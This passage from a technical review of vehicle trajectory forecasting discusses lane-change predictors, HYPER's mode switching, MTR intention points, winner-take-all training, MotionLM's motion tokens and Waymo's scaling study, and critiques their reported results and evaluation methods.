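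### Forecasting lane changes up to three seconds ahead

Patel, Griffin and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Future Lane Changes of Other Highway Vehicles using RNN-based Deep Models*, considered an autonomous vehicle whose sensors have just failed and that must choose an emergency manoeuvre using only its last few seconds of observations. They recorded more than 20 hours of highway driving from a Toyota test car and trained networks to predict whether each nearby car would change lanes to the left or right or stay in its lane.

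Their structural recurrent network uses separate LSTMs for the target car's own lane, the lane to its left and the lane to its right. Each LSTM reads the states of the target car and of the cars ahead and behind in that lane, and a fourth LSTM combines the three outputs. They tested histories of one, three and five seconds with horizons of one, two and three seconds, and averaged the results over all nine combinations.

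| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on real lane changes | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | 9.0% | 48.5% | 37.2% |
| Single LSTM | 15.8% | 43.3% | 37.6% |
| Structural recurrent network | 14.4% | 48.7% | 39.2% |

As in the comparison with MOBIL, a balanced accuracy of 33% is no better than guessing. The structural network's best result, for a one-second horizon with three seconds of history, was 12% better than the hidden Markov model's, but the average gain was only two percentage points. The two models did almost equally well on real lane changes, so the gain came mainly from fewer false alarms.

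The network still produced far too many false alarms for a planner. Patel and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of left changes, right changes and stays but tested it on real traffic, where nearly every car stays in its lane. Its overall accuracy was 14%, so it predicted a lane change for most cars that were not about to make one.

### Lane changes after a crash

Ordinary freeway data contains few cases of other drivers refusing to make room. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026, *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes*) collected such cases by flying a drone over a busy merging section in Nanjing during the morning peak on every working day for a year. They recorded 50 crashes and 1,374 lane changes by drivers who had to get around them.

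In 79.4% of lane changes after a crash, at least one driver in the target lane closed the gap instead of yielding, compared with 21.7% of ordinary voluntary lane changes and 28.6% of lane changes out of a merging lane that was ending. The lane changes after a crash took 18.5 seconds on average, and in 41% of them the cars were at some point within two seconds of colliding at their current speeds and headings.

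The forecaster is a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that turns random numbers into varied forecasts. An encoder takes one second of motion for the lane changer and four surrounding vehicles and outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve. The network draws random lists of numbers from that curve, and a decoder turns each list into a path. Another part of the network predicts, for each future moment, whether the driver behind the gap will yield, and the decoder receives that prediction too.

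The table gives the FDE in metres. For the variational models, it is the mean over 20 random forecasts.

| Model | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional social pooling | 0.045 | 0.321 | 0.754 | 1.437 | 2.204 |
| Plain variational model | 0.062 | 0.350 | 0.869 | 1.683 | 2.384 |
| Variational model with a transformer decoder | 0.046 | 0.326 | 0.768 | 1.472 | 2.149 |
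| The same, with the yielding forecast | 0.041 | 0.292 | 0.664 | 1.235 | 1.897 |

The full model's ADE and FDE were 6% to 9% lower than social pooling's at one and two seconds and 10% to 14% lower at three to five seconds. The gain came from forecasting whether the other driver would yield. Without that forecast, the model with the transformer decoder was about as accurate as social pooling.

Averaging over 20 draws is a demanding test because, even if a model's bell curve is exactly right, a random draw lands on average 1.4 times as far from the truth as the centre of the curve does. Chen and colleagues chose this score because no one can tell in advance which of a vehicle's forecasts will be the most accurate. They did not include a constant-velocity baseline, although the lane changers started at an average of only 1.3 m/s. A car at that speed covers 6.7 m in five seconds, so both models'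 misses of about 2 m are large.

Both models also forecast collisions, although no lane change in the test data ended in a crash. At five seconds, 3.1% of the social-pooling paths ran into the recorded path of another vehicle. At least one of the full model's 20 paths did so in 1.9% of cases, rising to 5.1% when the yielding forecast was removed. In one example, the driver crept forward at 0.65 m/s while the car behind in the target lane approached at 3.2 m/s and did not yield. Social pooling forecast an implausible path with large sideways errors and an ADE of 0.61 m, compared with 0.35 m for the full model.

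Chen and colleagues then tested the trained models at a second site in Nanjing and a third in Chongqing. The average displacement error at five seconds rose by 14% in Nanjing and 21% in Chongqing for social pooling, and by 7% and 10% for the full model.

### Smoothed data and splitting by vehicle

Abassi and colleagues argue that smoothing the noisy NGSIM recordings makes sequence models look better than they are. After they averaged each speed and gap value over 15 frames (1.5 seconds), the errors of their own formula had a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.934, which means that errors one frame apart were almost the same.

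Smoothing alone could produce this number. Two neighbouring 15-frame averages share 14 frames, so even pure noise would have an autocorrelation of 14/15, or 0.933, after smoothing. A model given only the last value can then explain 87% of the variation in the next one without having learned anything about drivers. A centred average also includes the seven frames after each moment, so smoothed inputs contain information from up to 0.7 seconds into the future.

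The effect shrinks quickly as the forecast horizon grows. The autocorrelation of smoothed noise falls to 0.47 after eight frames and to zero after 15, so smoothing can greatly inflate a one-step score but is unlikely to explain a 35% lower position error at five seconds. Abassi and colleagues did not train a recurrent network to measure the effect. Deo and Trivedi forecast positions and describe no such smoothing.

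A more serious risk is putting almost identical examples in both the training and test sets. Deo and Trivedi cut NGSIM into eight-second windows that start every tenth of a second, so neighbouring windows share 7.9 seconds. If a researcher assigned three quarters of these windows to training at random, 94% of the test windows would have an immediate neighbour in the training set. A network could then score well by remembering particular cars. Splitting by vehicle prevents this:

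1. Give every vehicle a unique label that includes the site and recording period, because vehicle numbers can repeat.
2. Assign whole vehicles to training or testing.
3. Cut each vehicle's track into windows only after that.
4. Calculate any scaling or other fitted settings from the training vehicles alone.

Deo and Trivedi held out a quarter of the trajectories, and Abassi and colleagues held out 20% of the vehicles. Telling vehicles apart is easy to get wrong. Abassi and colleagues counted 2,829 vehicles on I-80 and 2,844 on US-101 when they kept the sites separate, but only 3,060 drivers across both sites in their main experiments. They probably treated cars with the same number at the two sites as one driver. This would not put any car on both sides of the split, but it could combine two people's driving as if it were one person's.

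Even a correct split by vehicle leaves some overlap between training and test data, because a test car's neighbours may be training cars in the same traffic jam. Chen and colleagues split their lane changes at random, and because each crash had 27 on average, most crashes probably contributed to both training and testing. Their results from the other two sites are therefore better evidence of how the models would perform at a new crash.

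## Neural networks that let a driver's intention change during the forecast

Deo and Trivedi's network assigns one manoeuvre to the whole forecast, so a driver who follows the lane for two seconds and then pulls out gets the same label as one who pulls out immediately. To estimate how common such changes are, Huang, Rosman and colleagues (2021), in *HYPER*, labelled every tenth of a second in the Argoverse recordings with one of five driving modes. Almost 40% of the recordings contained more than one mode within three seconds.

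The forecaster HYPER is a hybrid automaton made of neural networks. From recordings, it learns the motion for each mode and the probabilities of switching between modes. It also takes the map as input.

The five modes are stop, slow forward, fast forward, left turn and right turn. An automatic procedure smooths each path and uses thresholds to label each moment. A moment counts as a turn if the heading changes fast enough, and otherwise its label depends on speed. These labels are only a rough guide to intention, because a driver who pulls away from a traffic light passes from stop to slow forward without changing intention. The 40% therefore includes ordinary acceleration.

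The modes also do not include lane changes. How a lane change is classified depends on the turning threshold, which Huang and colleagues give as 2.0 without a unit. A smooth four-second lane change to the left at 15 m/s turns the car at up to about 4.4 degrees per second, or 0.44 degrees per time step. It counts as a left turn followed by a right turn if the threshold is 2 degrees per second, but as straight driving if the threshold is 2 degrees per step.

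### How HYPER builds a path

1. An encoder LSTM reads two seconds of the car's positions and the nearby lane centrelines, and summarises them in 32 numbers.
2. For each future step of 0.1 seconds, a decoder LSTM reads the mode and position it generated at the previous step.
3. A small network, the transition function, turns the decoder's output into probabilities for the five modes.
4. A sampler picks one mode.
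5. Another small network, the motion function, takes that mode and the decoder's output and gives the centre of a bell curve for the next position. HYPER draws a position from the curve and returns to step 2.

Thirty passes make a three-second path. Deo and Trivedi's decoder never reads its own predicted positions, but HYPER's does, so its errors can compound.

Most of the training maximizes the likelihood of the recorded modes and positions. At each step, the loss is

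−ln P(recorded mode) − ln p(recorded position, given that mode)

A mode adds 0.11 to the loss if the network gave it a probability of 0.9, and 3.0 if the probability was 0.05. The bell curve always has a standard deviation of 1, so a 1 m miss adds 0.5 and a 3 m miss adds 4.5. The motion function must therefore predict the same spread for a parked car as for one entering an intersection.

### Choosing six paths out of 10²¹

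With five modes and 30 steps, there are 5³⁰, or about 10²¹, possible mode sequences. If a driver changes mode at most once, there are still 585. A planner can examine only a few forecasts, so the model has to choose which sequences to turn into paths.

Random draws from the transition function waste most of that handful. If a driver has a 10% chance of turning, six random draws contain no turn 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues therefore added a proposal function, a network that picks the mode at each step instead. Its inputs are the transition probabilities, the decoder's output and a summary of the paths HYPER has already generated for this driver. If the first three paths go straight, the proposal function can make the fourth one turn.

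During training, HYPER generates six paths, and the loss penalises the squared distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six. Thiede and Brahma showed that this method, called min-of-K training, makes a model spread its predictions too widely. HYPER limits this effect by using the proposal function only to choose paths, and the transition and motion functions to calculate how likely each path is. A further penalty keeps the proposal function close to the transition function.

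At test time, HYPER generates 50 paths and keeps six by farthest-point selection. It starts with the most likely path, then repeatedly adds the path whose endpoint is farthest from its nearest kept endpoint. Suppose five paths end 8, 20, 21, 22 and 30 m ahead, and the one at 21 m is the most likely. To keep three, the method takes 21 m, then 8 m, then 30 m, and drops the paths at 20 m and 22 m because they end so close to the one at 21 m. The largest distance from any dropped endpoint to its nearest kept one is always at most twice the smallest achievable with the same number of paths.

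The table separates the effects of these steps. Errors are the best of six forecasts, in metres, over three seconds.

| How HYPER drew the modes | How it chose six paths | minADE | minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition function | Drew only six | 1.19 | 2.43 |
| Transition function | Farthest-point, from 50 | 1.03 | 1.96 |
| Proposal function, ignoring earlier paths | Drew only six | 1.00 | 1.92 |
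| Proposal function, using earlier paths | Drew only six | 0.86 | 1.68 |
| Proposal function, using earlier paths | Most likely, from 50 | 1.13 | 2.51 |
| Proposal function, using earlier paths | Farthest-point, from 50 | 0.72 | 1.26 |

The full method cuts minFDE by 1.17 m, of which 0.75 m comes from the proposal function and 0.42 m from the selection. Keeping the six most likely paths was the worst way to select, because they tend to be near-copies of one another. Non-maximum suppression, which skips any path that ends too close to one already kept, came close to farthest-point selection with a 2 m threshold, where its minFDE was 1.30 m. With a 4 m threshold its minFDE rose to 1.49 m, and it sometimes ran out of valid paths and had to fill the remaining places at random.

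HYPER's probabilities are less useful than its paths. It rescales the likelihoods of the six paths it keeps to sum to one, ignoring the discarded paths that they represent. Suppose a driver has a 10% chance of turning, spread evenly over the 30 steps. Going straight then has a probability of 0.9, and turning at any given step has a probability of 1/300. If HYPER keeps one straight path and five turns, and the positions are equally likely under each, the rescaled probability of a turn is 1.8% instead of 10%.

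### How much of the gain comes from changing modes

Huang and colleagues compared HYPER with their own version of the manoeuvre LSTM, which used the same network, training and mode labels as HYPER but kept each path in one mode throughout. Each model made five forecasts, and the fixed-mode model made one for each mode. The last row shows the share of time steps at which the best forecast had the wrong mode.

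| | Fixed modes, 1 s | HYPER, 1 s | Fixed modes, 3 s | HYPER, 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minADE (m) | 0.41 | 0.32 | 1.06 | 0.80 |
| minFDE (m) | 0.52 | 0.40 | 1.94 | 1.47 |
| Wrong modes | 5.70% | 5.18% | 11.01% | 7.65% |

Few drivers change mode within one second, so if changing modes explained the whole gain, HYPER's advantage should grow with time. The relative reduction in the share of wrong modes does grow, from 9% at one second to 31% at three, but the reduction in position error (minFDE) barely changes, from 23% to 24%.

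Better selection probably explains part of the difference between HYPER and the fixed-mode model. HYPER's minFDE with five forecasts, 1.47 m, is lower than the 1.68 m of its six unselected forecasts, so the five almost certainly came from a larger pool. The fixed-mode model appears to have made only one path per mode, so it had no extra paths to select from. Without the proposal function, HYPER could still change modes, but six random draws had a minFDE of 2.43 m, worse than the fixed-mode model's 1.94 m with five forecasts. Changing modes therefore did not help until HYPER also sampled them well. A fairer comparison would give the fixed-mode model 50 paths, with several speeds for each mode, and the same selection method.

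HYPER's minFDE rose only from 1.26 m to 1.27 m when Huang and colleagues changed 5% of the training labels at random. However, random changes are easier for a network to ignore than systematic ones, such as a threshold that labels every slow lane change as straight driving. Huang (2022) extends the approach in a doctoral thesis, *Diverse Behavior Prediction through Deep Hybrid Models*, which handles ambiguous manoeuvres by learning a space of manoeuvre types meant to match human concepts. The thesis also adds a training loss that reflects the forecast's purpose, such as planning or warning the driver.

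### Goals and anchors instead of manoeuvres

A forecaster can also represent intention as a destination. TNT, short for "target-driven trajectory prediction", first chooses likely endpoints and then predicts a path to each one. Anchor-based models such as MultiPath start from a set of typical whole paths, called anchors, learned from the data. For each anchor, they predict a probability and a correction that fits the path to the scene.

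The next table compares them with HYPER and several variants, again with six forecasts over three seconds on Argoverse. The NLL figures can be compared only with one another.

| Model | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath | 0.80 | 1.68 | – |
| TNT | 0.73 | 1.29 | – |
| HYPER without modes | 0.87 | 2.00 | 78.46 |
| HYPER with a linear decoder | 0.79 | 1.38 | 45.86 |
| HYPER trained only on the best of six | 0.66 | 1.27 | 34.54 |
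| HYPER | 0.72 | 1.26 | 30.87 |

HYPER beats TNT by only 1 cm in minADE and 3 cm in minFDE. Huang and colleagues averaged HYPER over five runs but did not report the spread, so the difference may be chance. The variant trained only on the best of six had the lowest minADE but a worse NLL, the trade-off that Thiede and Brahma's result predicts.

A fixed goal is much less restrictive than a fixed manoeuvre, which may be why TNT does so well. A driver who goes straight and then turns left ends up in the street on the left, so one goal covers both modes. But a goal only loosely constrains timing. Suppose a car brakes at 2 m/s², then accelerates at 2 m/s², and after three seconds is exactly where it would have been at a steady speed. It falls at most 1.5 m behind its steady-speed position. Over eight seconds, the same pattern puts it up to 11 m behind. A model that lets modes change should therefore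 help more over Waymo's eight-second horizon than in HYPER's three-second test.

A dense set of candidate endpoints covers more destinations but needs more computation. As a compromise, the Motion Transformer (MTR), a leading forecaster on Waymo's benchmark, uses 64 fixed "intention points" for each type of road user. Each point is the average of a group of recorded endpoints, grouped by k-means clustering. Because the clustering doesn't use the map, many of the points land where no car could drive.

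Demmler, Hartung and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction*, replace the vehicles' fixed points with points from the map of each scene. They assign the car to a lane, then find everywhere it could reach by legal routes within eight seconds at 15 mph above the speed limit. Clustering reduces these places to 64 points. A mixed version clusters the map points together with the fixed ones and gives the map points three times the weight. The table shows minFDE for vehicles in metres.

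| Intention points | 3 s | 5 s | 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.61 | 1.32 | 2.63 |
| From the map | 0.66 | 1.37 | 2.57 |
| Mixed | 0.61 | 1.32 | 2.55 |

The map points reduced the error only at eight seconds, by 7 cm, and the mixed points reduced it by 9 cm. This makes sense because a car's speed and direction matter more than the road layout over three seconds. The gains are small enough to be partly noise. Cyclists kept their fixed points in all three versions, yet their average minFDE also fell, by 7% and 4%. Demmler and colleagues attribute this to the better vehicle points, which they think changed how the shared network uses the map, but it could also be ordinary variation between training runs.

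Map points also work poorly when drivers break the rules. Demmler and colleagues show a car entering an unmarked car park, an illegal U-turn, and a driver cutting across several lanes into oncoming traffic. The map-based model forecast all three poorly, while the versions with fixed or mixed points handled them. When a car ended within 1 m of a legal route, the map and mixed points gave errors about 20 cm lower than the fixed points. When it ended more than about 1.5 m away, the map points were worse than the fixed ones, and beyond 3 m the fixed points were the best of the three. Demmler and colleagues suggest leaving illegal manoeuvres to a separate module, but that module would have to forecast the most dangerous drivers.

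### Near-copies and misleading probabilities

MTR and many similar forecasters produce 64 paths and then cut them to five or six. They usually train with a winner-take-all loss, which updates only the path closest to the recorded future, along with its probability. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, show that this is essentially k-means clustering. Each recorded future belongs to its nearest path, and the best position for a path is the average of the futures that belong to it. This loss stops the paths from collapsing into one, but it splits a common intention among many of them.

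The probabilities then become misleading. Suppose a driver has a 70% chance of going straight and a 30% chance of turning right, and the model has 50 straight paths and 14 right turns. If the model splits each maneuver's probability evenly among its paths, each straight path gets 1.4% and each right turn gets about 2.1%. The five most probable paths are all right turns.

Wu and colleagues compared ways of getting five paths from three forecasters. The table gives minFDE in metres on the Waymo data.

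| Model | Five most probable | Non-maximum suppression | Merged clusters | Trained to give five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 10.99 | 10.78 | 4.97 | 3.71 |
| MTR | 6.34 | 5.86 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| EMP | 9.26 | 6.66 | 3.86 | 3.46 |

Merging groups the 64 paths by endpoint and takes the probability-weighted average of each group. It cuts the error by 44% to 58% compared with taking the most probable paths, without retraining. But a group's average can fall between two intentions. Wayformer's miss rate rose from 69.5% to 75.7% with merging, even though its minFDE fell by more than half.

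Wu and colleagues also tried to correct the probabilities by dividing credit for each recorded path among the nearby forecasts. If a recorded path lies 1.0 m from one forecast and 1.1 m from another, winner-take-all credits only the first. Their method, with equal probabilities and a standard deviation of 1 m, gives the two forecasts 53% and 47% of the credit. Retraining only the probability output this way cut Wayformer's minFDE for the five most probable paths by 31% on nuScenes, another driving dataset, but by only 6% on Waymo. For a planner that always needs the same number of forecasts, they recommend training the model to produce that number. HYPER's farthest-point selection also addresses near-copies, but Wu and colleagues did not test it.

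*Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid near-identical paths during generation. As in HYPER's proposal function, the network generates each path taking the earlier ones as input. The sequence runs from one forecast to the next, so each forecast keeps one mode from start to finish. The paper also changes the training rule to credit the earliest path that comes close enough to the recording, instead of the closest one, which encourages later paths to cover other behaviour.

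With the same encoder and winner-take-all training, generating the paths in sequence cut minFDE on Waymo from 1.17 m to 1.15 m. In HYPER, access to the earlier paths cut minFDE from 1.92 m to 1.68 m. The benefit is probably smaller here because the comparison model was much stronger and already had six outputs trained to differ. The new training rule improved mAP, Waymo's confidence-based score, from 0.409 to 0.420 but worsened minFDE to 1.19 m.

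Predicting six paths one at a time took 143 ms, compared with 69 ms for a strong competing model. A version that generates all the paths at once, with each path depending only on earlier ones in the sequence, took about 48 ms. This version won Waymo's 2025 interaction challenge, in which each forecast covers several road users. Its minFDE was 1.69 m, compared with 2.09 m for the next best entry in Zhou and colleagues' comparison. The two entries differ in many ways, so we can't tell from this gap how much generating paths in sequence helped.

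### Whether explicit modes still help

Recent forecasting models still benefit from keeping several distinct alternatives, but there is little evidence that people need to name these alternatives or that the alternatives need to change during a forecast.

*Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization* (Li, Balaci and colleagues, 2026) seems to offer strong evidence for explicit modes. The method clusters recorded paths into 12 modes. For each mode, an optimizer builds a forecast as a weighted average of recorded paths. The average must reproduce the car's past two seconds, and the weights favour paths from that mode. Removing the term that favours the mode raised minFDE over four seconds from 0.65 m to 1.46 m and the miss rate from 6% to 22%.

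But without that term, all 12 optimization problems are the same, so all 12 forecasts should be too. The experiment therefore compares 12 guesses with one, and min-of-K error tends to be lower with more guesses, whatever they represent. The data also came from cars driven by the autopilot in CARLA, a driving simulator, so it contains no human decisions.

In another experiment, they described each mode with logical rules about where the car would be and when. minFDE fell to 0.45 m with the true answers about which rules the car would satisfy, but rose slightly to 0.68 m with answers that a network predicted from the car's past. Deo and Trivedi found a similar gap when they gave their network the true manoeuvre, so in both cases the hard part was inferring the intention.

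*UniMM* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses unnamed modes that can change often. It simulates traffic for eight seconds and chooses a new mode for each road user every half-second. One version has 2,048 anchors, which allows about 10⁵³ mode sequences per driver. UniMM needs no proposal function to search them, because a simulator should produce each behaviour as often as it occurs in real traffic, whereas a planner needs a few forecasts that cover the possibilities.

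Their score measures how closely simulated driving matches the statistics of real driving, and higher is better. Without anchors, a model with 16 modes scored 0.734 and one with six scored 0.741, both trained to predict four seconds ahead. They suspect that the 16-mode model struggled to identify which mode was realistic. With anchors, realism kept improving from 64 modes to 2,048. But once they trained the models on driving the models had simulated themselves, six modes without anchors scored 0.762 and 2,048 with anchors scored 0.769.

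Training the six-mode model to predict four seconds instead of half a second raised its score from 0.695 to 0.741, even though the simulation used only the first half-second of each prediction. This suggests that a model benefits from learning where a driver is heading, even if it updates its prediction twice a second. It does not show that changing modes lowers forecast error, because UniMM has no version with fixed modes and its main score does not measure distance from the recorded path.

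*DeMo++* (2025) addresses the opposite risk, that the predicted intention changes too easily when the autonomous vehicle updates its forecast while driving. It represents the driver's intention separately from the motion over time, and passes both representations from one forecast to the next to keep the forecasts consistent.

The best recent case for explicit modes comes from traffic with several interacting drivers, where the number of mode sequences also grows exponentially with the number of drivers. *Multi-Agent Hybrid Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Yau, 2025) sorts road users into groups whose members strongly affect each other and uses discrete variables for how each group's interaction turns out. The model covered 24% to 48% more of the possible outcomes than earlier methods and matched the best of them on forecast error. A second model kept a mode sequence for each driver and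 used a hand-written assumption that drivers avoid collisions. Its forecasts were worse than those of a simpler version that ignored collisions.

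## Transformers that forecast all road users together

The manoeuvre LSTM and HYPER forecast one vehicle at a time. Most leading forecasters are now transformers, networks built mainly from an operation called attention, and some forecast several road users together.

Attention updates the description of one item, such as a car, using the descriptions of all the others. The network computes a list of numbers called a query for the car, and a key and a value for every item in the scene, including lane segments and traffic lights. It multiplies the query and each key number by number and adds up the products, which gives each item a score. After scaling, the scores become weights that add up to one:

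weight of item j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all items

The update is the average of the values, weighted by these weights. If a merging car's scores are 2 for the car beside the gap, 1 for the car ahead and 0 for a parked car, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. Training determines how the network computes queries, keys and values, and therefore how much weight each item gets.

Attention works with any number of road users in any arrangement, whereas Deo and Trivedi's social pooling requires a fixed grid. This flexibility suits intersections and roundabouts.

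### Two cars in one gap

Suppose two drivers, one on each side of a middle lane, both want to move into its only gap. In recordings of such scenes, one driver takes the gap while the other waits, and each driver takes it half the time. A model that forecasts the cars separately can correctly give each one a 50% chance of entering the gap. But if a planner multiplies the two forecasts, it gets a 25% chance that both cars enter and a 25% chance that neither does. The planner of an autonomous vehicle that also needs the gap would then overestimate the chance of it staying empty, which never happens in the recordings.

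A joint forecast gives the probability of each combined outcome, here 50% for "left enters, right waits" and 50% for the reverse. Building these outcomes from separate forecasts takes a lot of computation, because six possible paths for each of eight road users make about 1.7 million combinations. MTR scored combinations by multiplying the separate probabilities.

*MotionLM*, a 2023 forecaster from Waymo, produces joint forecasts directly. Joint forecasting reduced but did not eliminate contradictions in which two predicted vehicles, cyclists or pedestrians overlapped at some moment. The overlap rate was 4.0% with separate forecasts and 2.9% with joint forecasts from the same design.

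### Motion as a sequence of tokens

MotionLM uses the same method as language models, which predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. MotionLM's tokens are half-second pieces of motion.

The design starts from the vehicle's displacement in each half-second, along and across its initial heading. Each of these two numbers can take 128 values between −18 m and 18 m, spaced 0.28 m apart. Coding the displacement directly would need a vocabulary of 128 × 128 = 16,384 tokens. Vehicles change speed gradually, so each token instead gives the change in displacement since the previous step, with 13 possible values along each axis, or 13 × 13 = 169 tokens. A token for zero change repeats the last displacement, so a string of these tokens gives the constant-velocity baseline.

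A car at 14 m/s covers 7 m in half a second. If the 13 values run from −6 to +6, a lengthwise value of −3 shortens the next displacement by 0.85 m, equivalent to braking at 3.4 m/s². The strongest braking, at −6, is 6.8 m/s², and the gentlest, at −1, is 1.1 m/s². The model can represent milder braking only by mixing zeros with an occasional −1.

A forecast proceeds as follows:

1. An encoder uses attention to combine the map, the traffic lights and one second of everyone's motion into a description of the scene.
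2. A decoder gives each road user a probability for each of the 169 tokens.
3. The model draws one token for every road user at the same moment.
4. It adds each new displacement to the road user's position.
5. The decoder receives everyone's tokens so far, and the process repeats from step 2.

Sixteen repetitions produce an eight-second forecast of one possible future for the scene. Running the whole process again with new random draws produces other possible futures.

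### The probability of a joint future

The model's probability for a complete future is a product with one factor for each road user at each step:

P(future | scene) = product over steps t and road users n of P(token of n at t | everyone's tokens before t, scene)

For two road users over eight seconds, the formula has 32 factors. It assumes that road users choose independently within each half-second step, given the scene and the past. MotionLM justifies this by human reaction times, since an alert driver needs at least half a second to lift off the accelerator when the car ahead brakes.

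In the gap example, both cars might start to move over in the same step. From the next step on, each car's probabilities depend on what the other has just done, so one of them can back off. The assumption that cars move independently within a step fits worse when an unseen event affects two drivers at once. For example, if a light turns green during the forecast, two cars facing each other start together, but the model draws their first movements separately. *Trajeglish* (2023), a similar token model for simulating traffic, accounts for dependence between road users within a time step.

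MotionLM also varies how often the road users' forecasts can influence each other. A single network had a joint minFDE of 2.48 m when the influence stopped after the starting positions, and 2.39 m when it occurred every half-second. This 4% reduction in distance error is much smaller than the drop in overlaps, because two paths can each be close to the truth and still collide.

### Asking how one driver responds to another

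Because each token depends only on earlier ones, MotionLM can also predict how other road users will move given one road user's future path. It keeps that path fixed and samples tokens only for the others. In a test on pairs of road users, the minFDE for one of them improved from 1.22 m without the other's future path to 1.20 m when the model received that path step by step, and to 1.18 m when it received the whole path in advance.

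But the best-scoring version can wrongly forecast that a planned move is safe. Suppose an autonomous vehicle is stopped behind another car and its planner is evaluating a move forward. In recordings, a car behind moves forward because the car ahead has already left. A model that receives the follower's whole future uses its movement as evidence that the leader will leave too, so it forecasts that the plan is safe. The step-by-step version avoids this mistake, but it learns only from recordings, so an unrecorded cause can still make its forecasts wrong.

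### One-step imitation with a richer distribution

MotionLM is trained by behavioural cloning, but it outputs probabilities for motion tokens. At each step the network receives the recorded tokens up to that moment, and the loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the next recorded token. Because the network never receives its own predicted tokens in training, its errors can still compound in a rollout. The MotionLM paper acknowledges this but reports strong forecasts.

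The problem is milder here than in the cloned policies of Kuefler and colleagues, partly because those policies output a single bell curve, which averages a driver's options. A list of token probabilities can instead put half the weight on braking and half on accelerating. Half-second steps also give the model 16 chances to go wrong in eight seconds instead of 80, although each step is harder to predict. The MotionLM researchers suspect that the coarse tokens also help by hiding small position errors from the network.

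Recordings sometimes omit the cause of a driver's action, and richer model outputs do not fix this. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that brakes for an obstacle the recording vehicle's sensors could not detect. A token model trained on such recordings learns that cars sometimes stop for no reason, and then produces abnormal stops in rollouts. Wang and colleagues trained a second network to judge whether behaviour makes sense in the full simulated scene, and used its scores to raise or lower the token probabilities. This cut collisions in simulated traffic by 31% and traffic violations by 33% without retraining the original model. Other researchers fine-tune token models on the models' own simulated driving.

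### How many futures to draw

MotionLM groups its rollouts into six joint forecasts with non-maximum suppression and k-means clustering. The table shows how the number of rollouts affects a single network that forecasts two road users. The errors and mAP scores are averages over three, five and eight seconds and over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

| Rollouts | Joint minFDE (m) | mAP | Computing time (ms) |
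|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.59 | 0.146 | 20 |
| 32 | 2.49 | 0.154 | 28 |
| 64 | 2.44 | 0.159 | 44 |
| 128 | 2.41 | 0.163 | 76 |
| 256 | 2.40 | 0.166 | 138 |

Using 16 times as many rollouts takes seven times as long and reduces the error by 7%. Combining eight separately trained networks, with 512 rollouts each, reduced the error more, to 1.98 m, but this takes far more computing than a car could easily spare.

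At each step, MotionLM also samples only from the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them to reach 95% of the total probability. This improves typical rollouts, but if emergency braking has a 1% chance in some situation, the model may never forecast it, however many rollouts it draws.

### Waymo's scaling study

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested whether driving models improve predictably with more parameters, data and computing power, as language models do. Their model follows MotionLM's design and uses five seconds of history to forecast the movement of eight road users over 11 seconds. It predicts two tokens per second for each road user, or 176 tokens per example.

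The data came from Waymo cars with human safety drivers at the wheel. It covers 5.6 million miles and 447,000 hours, which makes it almost 800 times as long as Waymo's public motion dataset. Baniodeh and colleagues cut it into 30-second segments and divided those into 541 million overlapping examples.

They trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, using seven computing budgets that spanned a factor of more than 100. For each budget they found the model size with the lowest loss on held-out data. That lowest loss followed

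loss = a × C^b + L∞

where C is the computing used in training, b is negative and L∞ is a floor. Each tenfold increase in C removes the same fraction of the loss that remains above the floor. A power law without the floor fitted clearly worse.

The floor might reflect how unpredictable drivers really are, but the study can't establish this. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that limited data, overlap between examples and a short list of inputs, which contains no camera images, contribute to it. Neighbouring examples start only 1.5 seconds apart, so they share 14.5 of their 16 seconds.

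### Small models and a lot of data

For an amount of computing C, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.63 and the best number of examples as C^0.44. With ten times the computing, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and uses about 2.8 times as much data. For the same amount of computing, the best driving model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so it needs far more examples relative to its size. Baniodeh and colleagues think one reason is that most driving is uneventful, so it takes many hours of data to capture enough unusual behaviour. Small models suit forecasting because they can run quickly in a car.

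Public data is too limited for models to keep improving as they grow. When the MotionLM researchers trained models of four sizes on the Waymo dataset, mAP was 0.105 with 300,000 parameters, 0.171 with one million, 0.166 with nine million and 0.138 with 27 million. The largest model overfitted. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) found that larger token models did improve on the same dataset when the training set was enlarged with altered versions of the recorded examples.

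### Whether lower loss means better driving

Baniodeh and colleagues grouped 64 rollouts into 12 paths per road user and measured minADE and the average error of all 12 paths, weighted by their probabilities. The weighted error matters because scattered guesses do not lower it. Both errors fell as training compute grew. A power law describes the trend only roughly, and they warn that their range of training compute is too narrow to establish one.

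They then adapted each model to drive the autonomous vehicle in closed-loop simulation. After a short extra round of training, the model received a planned route and produced paths for that vehicle alone. Each simulation lasted 30 seconds and included some cars that replayed recordings and others controlled by learned models. Ten times a second, the model drew 128 rollouts and picked the one closest on average to all the others, with a bonus for progress along the route. It followed that path until the next draw.

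A simulation counted as a failure if the vehicle caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. The number of failures fell as training compute increased, following a similar curve that again levelled off towards a minimum. Earlier comparisons of different kinds of model had found that open-loop scores predicted closed-loop driving poorly, but the models compared here differed only in scale.

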